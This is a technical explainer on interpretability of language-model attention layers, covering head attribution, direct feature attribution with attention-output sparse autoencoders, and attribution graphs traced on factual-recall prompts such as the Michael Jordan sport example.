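Suppose a toy layer has three heads of dimension 2, and a feature has the slices (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.53, 0). Their lengths are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.53, which add up to 1.73. Dividing each length by this sum gives a head attribution of about 35 per cent each for heads 1 and 2 and 31 per cent for head 3.

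With more heads, the formula can make a feature that comes mostly from one head look spread out. Suppose that in a layer of GPT-2 Small, a feature's direction has unit length, one head's slice of it has length 0.9, and the other 11 heads have equal slices of length 0.13. The main head holds 81 per cent of the squared length, but its head attribution is only 38 per cent, because the lengths of the 11 small slices add up to 1.45.

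Features with a high attribution to a head do seem to reflect what that head does. In GELU-2L, a two-layer language model, Kissane and colleagues selected the 586 features with a head attribution of at least 60 per cent to a known induction head, which predicts that a token will be followed by whatever followed it earlier in the text. Of these, 450 passed a behavioural test for this kind of prediction, compared with only 3 of 500 features with an attribution below 10 per cent to that head.

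Head attribution depends only on the SAE's weights, so it is the same for every text. Direct feature attribution (DFA) concerns a single input. It uses the encoder, which computes the activation from $z^{\text{cat}}$. Before the SAE applies its activation function, which sets negative values to zero, the activation is a sum with one term per head:

$$f_k^{\text{pre}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_k^h \cdot z_i^h + b_k$$

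Here $w_k^h$ is the slice of the feature's encoder weights that multiplies head $h$'s output, and $b_k$ is a constant. The term $w_k^h \cdot z_i^h$ is the DFA of head $h$. It is negative if the head's output lowers the feature's pre-activation.

Suppose the encoder slices in the toy layer equal the decoder slices, the constant is zero, and the heads' outputs on some token are (2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The DFA is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for head 1, zero for head 2 and 0.53 for head 3. The feature's weights are spread across the three heads in similar proportions, but on this token only heads 1 and 3 activate it, and head 1 contributes more than twice as much as head 3.

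Because the SAE gives each feature one fixed direction, a feature always fills the heads' sections in the same proportions, whichever heads activated it. In the same example, the activation is 1.73, so the SAE reconstructs the three heads' outputs as (1.04, 0), (0, 1.04) and (0.92, 0). This gives head 2 a nonzero output, although it wrote nothing on this token. Unless another feature cancels that false output, it ends up in the error term.

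DFA splits the sum exactly, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing a head. If the feature in the example had an activation threshold of 1.5, removing head 3 would lower the sum from 1.73 to 1.2 and switch the feature off, even though head 3 supplied less than a third of the activation.

### Splitting by source token

Each $z$ vector is itself a sum over earlier tokens, so DFA can also show where in the text a feature gets its information. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the contribution of the token at position $j$ is

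$$\text{DFA}_k(j) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{ij}^h\; w_k^h \cdot W_V^h x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at that token, after the rescaling that precedes the attention layer. This is the same step that Chughtai and colleagues used to separate subject heads from relation heads, with a feature's encoder weights in place of the vector for an output word.

To continue the example with invented numbers, let head 1 put a weight of 0.8 on "Jordan", where its value vector is (2.4, 0), and 0.2 on "sport", where it is (0.4, 0). Head 3 divides its attention equally between the two, with values of (0.4, 0) at "Jordan" and (1.6, 0) at "sport". These give the outputs (2, 0) and (1, 0) from before. The contributions to the feature are:

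| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Jordan" | 1.15 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| From "sport" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.73 |

Heads 1 and 3 activate the same feature with information from different words. Neither the total for each head nor the total for each token shows this.

Kissane and colleagues applied both splits to a feature in GELU-2L that is active inside questions beginning with "Which". Over 10 million tokens, three heads each explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in its activation. Split by source token, the word "Which" accounted for more than half of the variation overall and over 95 per cent among activations above 2. The weaker activations came from a wider mix of tokens. They found a similar pattern for a feature active in texts about pets. Words such as "dog" and "canine" supplied most of its activation,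 and over 90 per cent of the variation among activations above 2.

### Why the slices should be measured after the output matrix

Head attribution has a weakness that Kissane and colleagues do not discuss, but that follows from the algebra of the OV circuit. The rest of the model never receives a head's $z$ vector directly. It receives $W_O^h z^h$, so only the product of the output and value matrices matters:

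$$W_O^h W_V^h = \left(\tfrac{1}{10} W_O^h\right)\left(10\, W_V^h\right)$$

In a model such as GPT-2, where every head has its own value weights, we could multiply head 2's value weights and any value bias by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. The model would make the same predictions, but head 2's $z$ vector would be ten times as long. To describe the same feature, the SAE would need the slice (0, 6) for head 2 instead of (0, 0.6).

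| Head attribution | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| Head 2 rescaled | 8% | 84% | 7% |

Head 2 now looks like the main source of the feature, although its role in the model has not changed. Rescaling the whole direction to length one would not help, because it shrinks all three slices by the same factor. DFA avoids this problem as long as the SAE describes the same feature, because the encoder slice for head 2 becomes ten times smaller as its $z$ vector becomes ten times larger, and their product stays the same.

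A tenfold difference is unlikely in practice because most training methods include weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours value and output matrices of similar size. But the shares in the example are so close that a factor of 1.2 on head 3 would move it from last place to first, so small differences in head attribution mean little.

A simple change makes the measure independent of this scaling. Instead of the slice itself, we can measure what the slice contributes to the residual stream:

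$$\tilde{s}_k^h = \frac{\|W_O^h d_k^h\|_2}{\sum_{m=1}^{H}\|W_O^m d_k^m\|_2}$$

For head 2, the output matrix is now ten times smaller and the slice ten times larger, so the result is the same as before. The Gemma 2 models also apply RMSNorm at the end of each attention block (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). RMSNorm divides the summed output by its overall size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division affects all heads equally and leaves their shares unchanged, but the multiplication favours heads that write to coordinates with large weights, so the measurement should include the learned weights.

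This correction applies to a finished SAE and can't undo the scaling's effect on training. An SAE minimises squared error, so if head 2's outputs are ten times larger, the same relative error in rebuilding them counts a hundred times as much. The SAE would probably devote more of its dictionary to head 2, and might not learn the same features. For the same reason, SAEs trained before and after $W_O$ may not find the same features. The activations at both points contain the same information about what reaches the residual stream, but training on them gives different weight to errors in different directions.

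### Following a feature back through several layers

A feature at "of" may depend on something that an earlier head wrote at "Jordan". This is composition, and it is what Kissane and colleagues' third method, recursive DFA, traces. It combines attention-output SAEs with residual-stream SAEs from another project. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and freezes two sets of numbers at the values they had in that run, the attention weights and the scaling factors of LayerNorm. With those fixed, everything an attention layer does is linear, and the activation of a feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier parts of the model. The steps are:

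1. Choose an active attention feature $k$ at position $i$, for example at "of".
2. Split its activation by source token, and choose a token $j$ that contributes strongly, such as "Jordan".
3. Replace the residual stream at that token with its SAE reconstruction plus the error term. Each residual-stream feature then makes its own contribution to feature $k$.
4. Choose one of these residual-stream features and split its activation between the token's embedding and the earlier attention and MLP layers.
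5. Split the output of an earlier attention layer into the features of that layer's own SAE.
6. Choose one of those and return to the first step, with "Jordan" as the new current position.

In the third step, the contribution of residual-stream feature $r$ is

$$\text{DFA}_k(j, r) = f_r(x_j)\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{ij}^h\; w_k^h \cdot W_V^h\,\text{LN}(d_r)$$

where LN stands for LayerNorm with its scale frozen. In one of their examples, the text describes a photographer called Amanda Heyman and continues with "She". A layer 3 feature at "She" gets part of its activation from the token "anda", the end of the first name. One of the residual-stream features at that token is active on names ending in "anda", and another on "Amanda" in particular.

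A second example traces a layer 10 feature at the end of the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The word "is" contributes 0.52 to this feature, more than "friend" (0.31) or "Dave" (0.11). Kissane and colleagues follow one residual-stream feature at "is" back to layer 2, where an attention feature is active on tokens that come after "Dave". They conclude that the model carries information about Dave to the end of the sentence through "is".

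The route exists, but the residual-stream feature chosen for tracing contributes only 0.06 of the 0.52 total from "is". The error term contributes 0.13, nearly twice as much as the largest single feature. The MLP layer in block 5 adds the most to the chosen feature, and the method can't trace through that layer.

MLP layers are a serious obstacle to tracing factual recall with recursive DFA. Their neurons remain non-linear even when the attention weights are frozen, and Kissane and colleagues' tool follows only the connections between attention layers. In the Google DeepMind study of athletes, MLP layers 2 to 6 looked up the sport at the last token of the name. On a prompt about an athlete's sport, recursive DFA could trace back from "of" to the name and show which residual-stream features the heads read there, but it would stop at the MLP layers and not show how they turn the name into a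 sport.

Freezing the attention weights also means that the method shows what a head moved, given where it attended, but not why it attended there. If "Michael Jordan" were replaced by another athlete, some heads might attend elsewhere, and one could not predict that from a trace made on the original prompt.

### How good the first SAEs were

Kissane and colleagues published the following figures in 2024. For the last two columns, two coauthors inspected 30 randomly chosen features per SAE and judged whether each had a clear interpretation. Gemma-2B is the 2-billion-parameter model from the first Gemma generation, not the Gemma 2 family.

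| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% | 51–85% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% | 41–77% |
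| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% | 44–80% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% | 47–83% |

On average, the raters could interpret 80 per cent of the GPT-2 features. Their standard was fairly strict, since a feature had to show a clear pattern both across the 20 texts on which it was most active and in a random sample of weaker activations. But the judgement is subjective, and Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions. The percentages also exclude dead features, which were never active in 100,000 inputs. With 30 features per layer, the intervals are too wide to rank most layers. For example, the 60 per cent for layer 8 and the 77 per cent for layer 9 could easily come from equally interpretable SAEs.

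The Gemma-2B SAE is weaker on every measure. It uses 90 features per token, more than four times as many as any of the GPT-2 SAEs, but recovers less of the loss. A larger model may compute more features, as the paper suggests, so part of the higher count may be unavoidable. Kissane and colleagues also used a different loss function for this SAE, and say that limited computing power probably kept all their SAEs well short of the best possible trade-off between sparsity and loss recovered.

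Loss recovered is a poor basis for comparing attention-layer SAEs with residual-stream SAEs. Suppose zeroing one attention layer raises the model's prediction error by 0.2, and substituting the SAE's reconstruction raises it by 0.04, so the SAE recovers 80 per cent. Zeroing the residual stream might raise the error by 8, so an SAE that raises it by 0.4 recovers 95 per cent, even though this increase is ten times as large as the attention-layer SAE's. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend also recording the raw increase in error.

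Lieberum and colleagues did so for Gemma 2 and found that the increase was consistently larger for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP SAEs, although the SAEs failed to reconstruct roughly the same share of the variation at all three sites. Their explanation is that one layer's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect. The smaller increase for attention SAEs is therefore not evidence that they capture their layer more completely.

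SAEs that reconstruct well on average can also fail on a particular task. Kissane and colleagues tested the GPT-2 SAEs on sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. In layers 1 to 6, substituting the reconstruction left the model's preference for the right name roughly unchanged. In layers 7 and 8 the preference weakened noticeably. In the last three layers it became stronger, but the model's predictions as a whole moved far from the original ones, which suggests that the reconstruction had disrupted the model's computation. This happened even though the SAEs for layers 9 and 10 recover 83 and 85 per cent of the loss on ordinary text.

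One possible reason, according to the paper, is that late layers contain separate features for individual names, each too rare for the SAE to learn well. The same could happen with facts, because extraction heads tend to be in later layers and any one athlete appears in very little of the training text. Before using an attention-output SAE to study factual recall, a researcher should check that the model still answers the factual prompts correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original attention output.

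### Which attention SAEs are available

Several groups have trained attention-output SAEs since then, and Google DeepMind has openly released two large sets for newer models. Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope in August 2024. *Gemma Scope 2*, its successor for the Gemma 3 models, followed in December 2025 with a public announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) and a technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Both releases follow Kissane and colleagues in stacking the $z$ vectors of all heads and training one SAE on them before $W_O$, so head attribution and DFA work the same way.

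| Release | Models | Layers with attention SAEs | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | all 12 | 24,576 or 49,152 |
| | Gemma-2B | layer 6 | 16,384 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | about 16,000 and 66,000 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | about 16,000 and 131,000 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | all | about 16,000 and 256,000 |

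Training the first Gemma Scope suite, which also covers MLP layers and the residual stream, took more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, compared with hundreds of millions to a few billion for Kissane and colleagues' SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues released several versions for every layer, with different levels of sparsity. The release has no attention SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model or for the chat version of the 9-billion one, only residual-stream SAEs at three layers of each.

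Lieberum and colleagues also measured how the reconstruction error changes with position in the text. For a middle-layer attention SAE in Gemma 2 9B, the error was close to zero at the first tokens, rose quickly, and was almost flat after about 100 tokens. Prompts about a single fact are usually much shorter than that, so the SAE may reconstruct them better than the published averages suggest, although they tested ordinary text rather than factual prompts.

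Gemma Scope 2 provides the missing SAEs for larger models and chat models. Every SAE for a base model has a counterpart that McDougall and colleagues trained further on conversations. The attention SAEs for all layers come with a target L0 of 10 or 100. At four depths in each model, researchers can also choose targets of 50 or 150 and a dictionary of about 64,000 features. For one combination of size and sparsity at these depths, the release includes versions trained from different random starting points. If a feature's spread over heads differs between these versions, the spread probably reflects the SAE's training more than the model's structure.

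The release also contains transcoders, which use sparse features to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input. With the attention weights frozen, the connections between transcoder features are linear, so transcoders can be used to continue the trace past the point where recursive DFA stops. However, their approximation error adds to the part of the model's activity that the trace leaves unexplained.

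According to the technical paper, these attention SAEs take the stacked $z$ vectors as input. The download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists them under the name "attn_out", so users could easily feed in the summed update after $W_O$ by mistake.

There is less public information about how interpretable the new attention features are. Human raters examined features from three layers of Gemma 2 9B, including attention features. The main purpose was to compare types of SAE, and the raters found little difference between the types. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues replaced the human raters with a language model that writes an explanation of a feature and then uses it to predict which texts activate the feature, but the scores in the main text of their paper cover only residual-stream SAEs.

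None of the three releases covers Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, the models from which most of the head-level evidence on factual recall comes. A researcher who wants to know which features L16H20 writes in Pythia-2.8B would have to find or train another SAE. They could instead identify the extraction heads again in a Gemma model, for which SAEs already exist.

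## A worked case, from an athlete's name to a sport

An attention-output SAE describes what heads write. A researcher can also start with a feature already present at the athlete's name and look for the heads that read it. Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones did this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of short research notes. They used an 18-layer language model and an SAE trained on its residual stream at layer 9, with about 256 features for each dimension of the stream.

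The three researchers ask readers to treat their notes as preliminary, like experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. Finding a circuit usually requires ablating one component after another on hundreds or thousands of example prompts. The researchers hoped to save labour by using a trained SAE to form good hypotheses from a single prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

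### Which feature at "Jordan" matters

Many features are active at "Jordan", and most have nothing to do with sport. The researchers gave each one an attribution score:

$$\text{attr}_k = f_k(x)\; d_k \cdot \nabla_x\big(\text{logit}(\text{basketball}) - \text{logit}(\text{golf})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at "Jordan" in layer 9, $f_k(x)$ is the feature's activation and $d_k$ is its decoder direction. The gradient $\nabla_x$ describes how the logit difference at "of" responds to small changes in $x$. Its dot product with $d_k$ is the effect of one more unit of the feature. Multiplying that effect by the activation estimates how far the logit difference would fall if the feature were absent.

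The following invented numbers show why the score uses a difference between two logits.

| Feature | Activation | Effect per unit on "basketball" | Effect per unit on "golf" | Score from "basketball" alone | Score from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Sport in general | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Team sports | 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If we looked only at the logit of "basketball", the general sport feature would rank first, even though it doesn't help identify the right sport. Subtracting the logit of "golf" removes that feature's effect. The team-sports feature remains because golf is not a team sport, so the ranking still depends on which rival sport we subtract.

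On the real prompt, one feature clearly had the highest score. It is most active on texts with words such as "layup", "half-court" and "point guard". The top feature for Babe Ruth responded to baseball text ("Dodgers", "Orioles"), and the one for Serena Williams responded to tennis text ("WTA"). The model had therefore added the sport to the residual stream at the name by layer 9, which fits the enrichment stage that Geva and colleagues describe.

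A feature like this also acts as a detector for basketball, since it is active only when a weighted sum of the residual stream exceeds a threshold. Researchers normally train such detectors on labelled examples, but here a single prompt was enough to find one in the dictionary. Three athletes are too few to show how reliable it is. A better test would be to run the 1,500 athletes from the Google DeepMind study through the model and count how often the feature is active for basketball players and inactive for the rest.

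The attribution score is also only an estimate, because a gradient describes small changes and removing a feature may be a large one. Suppose a head already puts 0.99 of its attention on "Jordan". The slope of the softmax at that point is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a head that puts half its attention there. If a feature directs the first head's attention to the name, the score would count almost none of that effect, even if removing the feature would shift the attention elsewhere. In the same set of notes, Anthropic researchers point out that such gradient estimates are not always accurate. The estimates are popular because intervening on every feature separately is slow. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses similar linear estimates to find the important features and the connections between them.

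### The surname test

Some other high-scoring features had no obvious connection with sport and respond to the ends of names in general. One is active on "Judas Priest", another on "John Cena" and a third on "Carl Jung". These features scored highly for "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not for "Williams". The researchers guessed that the model associates tennis with the first name "Serena" alone, but needs the full names of the other two athletes to identify their sports.

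To test this, the researchers replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith", as in "Fact: Serena Smith plays the sport of". The model still predicted the same sport when the "Judas Priest" feature had a low score on the original name, but its prediction got worse when the score was high. The researchers regard this as further evidence that early layers merge the tokens of a name before the model looks up facts about the person.

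The split was exact, but the sample was small. Replacing the surname also changes every other feature that depends on it, so the test doesn't show that the model needs the "Judas Priest" feature itself. To test that, one would have to remove the feature and leave the name "Jordan" in place.

It is also odd that features for the ends of unrelated names favour basketball over golf. Perhaps they make later heads attend more to the end of the name and so pick up more of the basketball feature. The gradient would include this effect, because a change at "Jordan" alters the keys that heads compute there.

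### Which heads can read it

Next, the researchers passed the direction of the basketball feature through the OV circuits of the model's heads and measured which words the result favoured:

$$\text{score}_h = (w_{\text{basketball}} - w_{\text{golf}})\cdot \text{norm}\big(W_O^h W_V^h d_k\big)$$

As before, $w$ is a word's row in the unembedding matrix, and norm stands for normalisation. This calculation needs no prompt and estimates what a head would add to the prediction if it attended to a position containing only this feature.

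Many heads, across many layers, had a high score. The top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14, and their top words were about basketball, such as "basket" and "NBA". The same heads turned the baseball feature into baseball words and the tennis feature into tennis words, so they convert whichever of these sports is present into matching words and are not specific to basketball. Anthropic's team compares them with the head in Pythia-2.8B that Google DeepMind used as a classifier for sports, and with Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads.

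This is good evidence that several heads can read one feature and push the prediction towards the same answer. These heads are also unlikely to form a shared unit, since we can recognise the sport in what each would write on its own. But we can't tell from this whether the heads' effects add up or are redundant, because a backup head could have the same OV circuit as an active one.

### What the weights leave open

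The OV scores don't show whether any of these heads attends to "Jordan" when the model processes "of". A head that could turn the feature into "basketball" might attend mostly to the previous word. This is easy to check by recording each head's attention weight from "of" to "Jordan", ideally on prompts about many athletes.

Nor do the scores show how much each head contributes on the prompt. For that, we need to multiply the effect of the head's OV circuit by the feature's activation and by the attention weight:

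$$c_h = A^h_{\text{of, Jordan}}\; f_k(x_{\text{Jordan}})\; (w_{\text{basketball}} - w_{\text{golf}})\cdot W_O^h W_V^h\,\text{LN}(d_k)$$

The scale of LayerNorm comes from the actual run. (The final normalisation adds a factor that is the same for every head.) With an activation of 4 and three invented heads, the ranking can reverse:

| | Effect of the OV circuit per unit | Attention to "Jordan" | Contribution |
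|---|---|---|---|
| Head P | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Head Q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Head R | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The published score has a further weakness if its normalisation divides each head's output by its size, as LayerNorm does. A head that writes a vector of length 0.3 would then score as highly as one that writes a vector of length 3 in the same direction. Both formulas also assume that the feature's direction is still intact when a head in layer 13 or 14 reads it, although the layers after layer 9 may have changed the residual stream at "Jordan". Repeating the analysis with an SAE trained just below those heads would test this assumption.

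Finally, the scores don't show whether the model would lose the answer without these heads. Testing this requires ablating the five heads at "of", one at a time and then all together, and comparing the effects to check for redundancy. A narrower experiment would remove only the basketball feature from what the five heads read at "Jordan".

Even if these heads contribute most to the answer, removing them might not change it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a prompt in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to repeat the name "Sally" after "Aunt". They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads to change the prediction, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention weights of all the others. They suspect that other heads start attending to the name once the first ones stop, as in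 the Hydra effect. It therefore makes sense to run the joint ablation twice, once with later attention weights free to change and once with them frozen.

Removing the basketball feature itself might also do less damage than its score suggests, if the model can look up the sport again later. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied such alternative routes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they allowed only selected layers to process Merkel's name. The other layers received activations from the same prompt with Bill Gates's name in place of Merkel's. They then searched for a set of layers that still led to "German" but would fail if any one layer were removed, skipping as many layers as possible at each step.

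The model usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, the team also found at least one other set of layers that was enough, and this set was longer and deeper in the model. These experiments involve whole layers at the subject's name, so they do not test for spare heads at the last position. They also show what the model can do when its normal activity is replaced, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary prompt. Still, an ablation at layer 9 alone could miss a later lookup of the same sport.

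### The same prompt as an attribution graph

A year after the athlete study, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) returned to the Jordan prompt with a method that can follow features through MLP layers. Its 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent.

Their method replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version used here, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

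$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

For a given prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back in, so that every activation matches the original model. They also freeze attention and normalisation, as in recursive DFA, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph has one node for each of these and for each likely output word. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

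$$\text{edge}_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route between the two, along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of any heads on the way. The full graph is enormous, so the researchers prune it. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

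In the graph for the Jordan prompt, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". This resembles the division between relation heads and subject heads in Pythia-2.8B, although the evidence here comes from features instead of heads.

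Some groups, including the one for Michael Jordan, also have direct edges to the word "basketball". These edges involve no later MLP features, so the information travels from "Jordan" to "of" only through the OV circuits of attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues say this is consistent with the 2024 athlete study.

They also intervened on the features, which the earlier team had not done. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" but a smaller one on the other group, as expected if the two paths run mostly in parallel. Suppressing the basketball features in between also had a large effect.

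These tests are stronger evidence than a gradient score, but they have limits. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed, so the heads could not attend to different tokens in response. The group for Michael Jordan also contains some features that respond to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy". The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute for the MLP layers. Without the added error terms, the model using its largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Adding the errors back makes the activations match on one prompt, but doesn't guarantee that the two models compute them in the same way.

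The main drawback for studying cooperation between heads is that each edge sums the heads' contributions. The graph would show the same edge of 1.2 from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" whether one head contributed 1.2, three heads contributed 0.4 each, or one contributed 2.0 while another subtracted 0.8.

Kamath and colleagues developed head loadings to split these totals. Between distant layers, the number of possible routes is too large. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing four layers can pass through one of the heads or bypass them all at each layer, which gives 13⁴ = 28,561 routes before we count the different token positions. They therefore train a residual-stream SAE at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so no edge can pass through a chain of heads. The loading of head $h$ on the edge from feature $s$ at position $j$ to feature $t$ at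 position $i$ is

$$\text{loading}_h(s,t) = f_s\, f_t\, A^h_{ij}\; d_t \cdot W_O^h W_V^h d_s$$

For the Jordan prompt, this would show how much of the basketball feature at "Jordan" each head passes on to a similar feature at "of". However, the edges no longer bridge the MLP layers linearly, so those parts of the graph may hold only for that prompt.

Some published examples are close to factual recall. On a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku turns features for "small" into features for "large", but this task draws on vocabulary rather than facts about an entity. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, a fairly small set of heads carries the letter of the right option, but the right year is already in the prompt.

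### Facts that need two steps

Much of the later feature-level work uses questions that combine two facts. A common test case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *MicroLens* (2026), Haiku reaches the answer through an internal representation of Texas, and replacing it with a representation of California changes the answer to "Sacramento".

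*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later traced the same kind of prompt in an open model, Gemma 2 2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. A language model writes four or five variants of the prompt with different entities to make the features easier to label. Attention stays frozen, as in the original method.

*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping of nodes and applies it to questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, intervening on one group, labelled "capital city first token", made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93 per cent. The graph also contained many groups with labels about other states and their capitals, but these hardly affected the answer, so a sensible label doesn't prove that a group of features matters.

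*MicroLens* studies the transfer between positions in Gemma 3 4B. It uses no SAE features and instead reads words directly from the residual stream with tools called lenses. In 92 per cent of cases, one of these lenses showed the state before the capital, typically with the state at layer 23 and the capital at layer 27 of 34. Replacing the state at the city's token with another usually made the model answer with the other state's capital, but only when the swap was made before about layer 25. By then, the state had been copied from the city's token to the last token. Attention must have carried it there, and the next step would be to identify the heads responsible.

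### Facts that depend on the date

Some facts change with time, so the model needs to use the year in the prompt as well as the subject. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) uses questions about sport, politics and culture to look for features that represent the year, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

They found 31 features, mostly in layers 4 to 7, that were active at the year in every prompt, whatever the year. Reversing these features made the model favour the answer it would give without a stated year. For questions about 2020, the overlap with the expected answers (F1, where 1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.91 to 0.38. Reversing 31 arbitrary features also lowered it, to 0.74, but barely changed which type of answer the model preferred. So the loss of accuracy is partly a general effect of reversing features, while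 the change of preference seems specific to the time features.

Adding a year worked less well. For each year, the team took questions that did not name it and amplified about 40 features specific to that year. For 2020, this raised F1 from 0.07 to 0.18, well below the 0.35 the model reached when the question stated the year. The team suggests that the intervention may change how the model represents the year but not how its attention heads use that information. They could not check this because their transcoders cover only MLP layers.

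### The few studies that also name heads

Very few studies connect a recalled fact, SAE features and individual heads. The athlete study does so using only the model's weights. The closest later case is Ferrando and colleagues' study of features for known and unknown entities, which also measures how particular heads behave on factual prompts.

In Gemma 2 2B, researchers identified L18H5 and L20H3 as extraction heads that matter across several kinds of entity. Both heads attend more to an entity's name when the model knows the entity. The researchers then raised the "unknown entity" feature at the end of the name, which reduced the heads' attention to the name even when the model knew the entity. Raising the "known entity" feature increased their attention. Other heads in the upper layers responded too, but less strongly. In the 9-billion-parameter version, raising the "unknown" features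 had a subtler effect.

These features influence whether a head reads the name, but they don't contain the answer. The athlete study identified a feature for the answer but didn't measure attention. Neither study traced a feature such as "basketball" through a specific head on a real prompt and then removed that head to see how the answer changed.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace the Dallas prompt head by head in Gemma 2 2B in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, but without SAE features. They split each head's query and key weights into pairs of directions and look for the few signals along them that cause the head to attend where it does. Because the directions come from the model's own weights, the method requires no trained dictionary and has no reconstruction error. But the signals can be harder to interpret. On a different task, in which the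 model chooses between two names, only 31 per cent of the signals in Gemma 2 2B had a description that passed their statistical test, compared with 63 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

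## What attention-layer features add to residual-stream features

The basketball feature that Anthropic's researchers found at "Jordan" came from an SAE on the residual stream. When such a feature is active, we know that some information is present at a position, but not which layer put it there. An active feature in an attention-output SAE represents information that the attention layer has just written, and we can split its activation by head and by source token. Training and checking a second set of SAEs is a lot of work, so the extra detail should lead to findings that researchers can confirm without SAEs. Kissane and colleagues offer three such findings, all in GPT-2 Small.

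### Where the information came from

Because the residual stream is a running sum, so is the activation of a residual-stream feature after block $\ell$, before the threshold:

$$f_k^{\text{pre}} = e_k \cdot x_i^0 + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} e_k \cdot a_i^{\ell'} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} e_k \cdot m_i^{\ell'} + b_k$$

Here $e_k$ holds the feature's encoder weights and $b_k$ is a constant. After ten blocks of GPT-2 Small, this sum has one term for the embedding, ten for MLP layers and 120 for individual heads. For a feature in an attention-output SAE, only the 12 heads of one layer contribute.

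Suppose a basketball feature has an activation of 6 at "of" after layer 14. Here are five invented ways in which it could have got there, in units of activation:

| | Present before layer 14 | Heads in layer 14 | MLP in layer 14 | Residual-stream feature | Attention-layer feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| One head | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Three heads | 0 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
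| Two opposed heads | 0 | 9 − 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| MLP layer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

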